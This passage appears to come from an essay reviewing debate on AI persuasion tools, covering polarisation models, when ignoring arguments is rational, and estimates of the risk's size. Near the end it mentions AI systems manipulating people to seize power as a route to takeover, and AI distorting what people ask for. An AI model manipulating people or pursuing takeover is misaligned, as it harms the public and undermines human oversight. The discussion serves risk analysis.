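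The model assumes that opinion stays where a leader moves it. If opinion drifts back as quickly as it did after the British policy experiments, leaders have much less reason to shape it years ahead. The model also requires leaders to be unsure what they will want later. A party that always wants lower taxes has no change of mind to prepare for. Finally, the model assumes that the party out of power can't persuade anyone, and that it is as hard to convince people of something true as of something false.

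The model also leaves out hostility between the two sides, along with the violence and gridlock it can cause. A leader who had to govern a country with these problems might prefer a less divided one. The model therefore shows a possible motive for dividing the public, but it is not evidence that leaders act on that motive.

### When it makes sense to ignore arguments

It can be sensible to ignore clever arguments, as Benquo described. Suppose a person hears 100 convincing arguments and can't tell which ones are traps. If acting on a sound argument gains them 10 and acting on a trap loses them 20, then ignoring all the arguments is better than acting on all of them when 34 or more are traps.

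| Sound arguments | Traps | Result of acting on all of them | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 800 − 400 = +400 | Listen |
| 60 | 40 | 600 − 800 = −200 | Ignore them all |

In the second row, most of the arguments are still sound, but the person does better by ignoring them all, including the 60 good ones. The change can also be sudden. People keep listening as the share of traps grows, then stop when it passes one in three, because listening now does them more harm than good. They might then ignore a true warning about a pandemic or an AI system.

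People can also listen only to sources they trust. This works well if they trust the right ones. A patient can take a good doctor's advice without being able to judge the medical argument. But if people trust whoever seems to be on their side, as Benquo suggested they might, they will ignore true warnings from the other side.

Some defences could add to the distrust. For example, an assistant could answer each argument its user hears with the most persuasive counterarguments. Wei Dai has asked whether, if everyone had one, people would be afraid to send a friend an argument in case the assistant convinced the friend of the opposite.

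Kokotajlo's essay ends with a short story by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, in which distrust spreads further than anyone intended. A general wants to stop people from criticising a new rule, so his machines use thousands of fake accounts to start an online quarrel about how the government makes rules. The plan works, but at dinner that evening his daughter says she has been reading about the quarrel and isn't sure she trusts the rule-making process.

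The experiments so far mostly point to the opposite problem, with people accepting chatbots' claims too readily. But the participants had little to lose by being wrong. Someone who has lost their savings to a chatbot might be much less willing to listen to the next one.

### Whether the problem is really about AI

Commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some values, which he called "attractive", spread more easily than others under any technology, so he didn't see the problem as being about AI. He thought new technology might change which values are attractive, but probably not by much, so the values that spread would mostly be ones that are already common. In his view, nobody could use persuasion tools to fill the world with paperclip enthusiasts, because rivals promoting something more appealing would beat them.

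People usually hope that the values they find attractive are also good, since thought and discussion tend to favour wiser versions of what people already value. New circumstances could break that link, but so could anything else that changes how people argue, including better education. Christiano thought it mattered how much persuasion improved relative to the other skills that shape the future, and he wasn't sure AI would make that ratio worse.

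Kokotajlo agreed that the problem was about the spread of ideas and not specifically about AI, but disagreed with much of the rest:

- Ideas take time to adapt, as species do. If technology changes quickly enough, the ideas that win may not be ones that are already common.
- Even without new technology, there is little reason to expect attractive values to be good. The same goes for beliefs. Reality corrects some false ones, but plenty remain popular.
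- Education has not recently made societies much more rational, as far as he could tell, and the internet has probably had a larger effect.
- Persuasion tools give an advantage to whichever ideologies control the technology platforms.

The last of these is his best reply. The most appealing ideas might well win if everyone had the same tools, as Christiano expected, but if only some people have them, an unappealing idea with a powerful backer could beat an appealing idea without one. Christiano also granted that AI might change persuasion unusually sharply, which is a reason for caution. He granted too that changes in values could be permanent, because people with the new values wouldn't want to go back.

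### How much it matters

Barnes thought the threat was "maybe 10x smaller" than ordinary failures of alignment. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's estimate of a 5% chance that persuasion matters more than alignment. For example, if there were a 5% chance that persuasion mattered twice as much as alignment and a 95% chance that it hardly mattered, it would matter about a tenth as much on average.

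Barnes's figure covers only the part of the problem distinct from alignment. She added that one could also say that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in a quarter of the scenarios where something like an alignment failure leads to catastrophe. She later thought her essay had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before AI systems that pursue their own goals. The bigger risk might come after people had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if AI systems did what people asked but also distorted how people decided what to ask for.

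Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could do much to prevent the problem, but thought that knowing how likely it was would help people prepare. He also said that people who worried less about alignment than he did, or expected AI to develop more slowly, should be more interested in persuasion tools.

Linch ranks persuasion higher than either of them, as one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, whereas many people in AI safety treat it as one of many to track. This is partly because Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with people using tools on each other, while Linch also includes AI systems that manipulate people to take power themselves. Linch thinks this ability is central to many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Since the METR assessment that cast doubt on how early superhuman persuasion would arrive, Linch has also leaned towards seeing a pause in AI as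 the greater priority.
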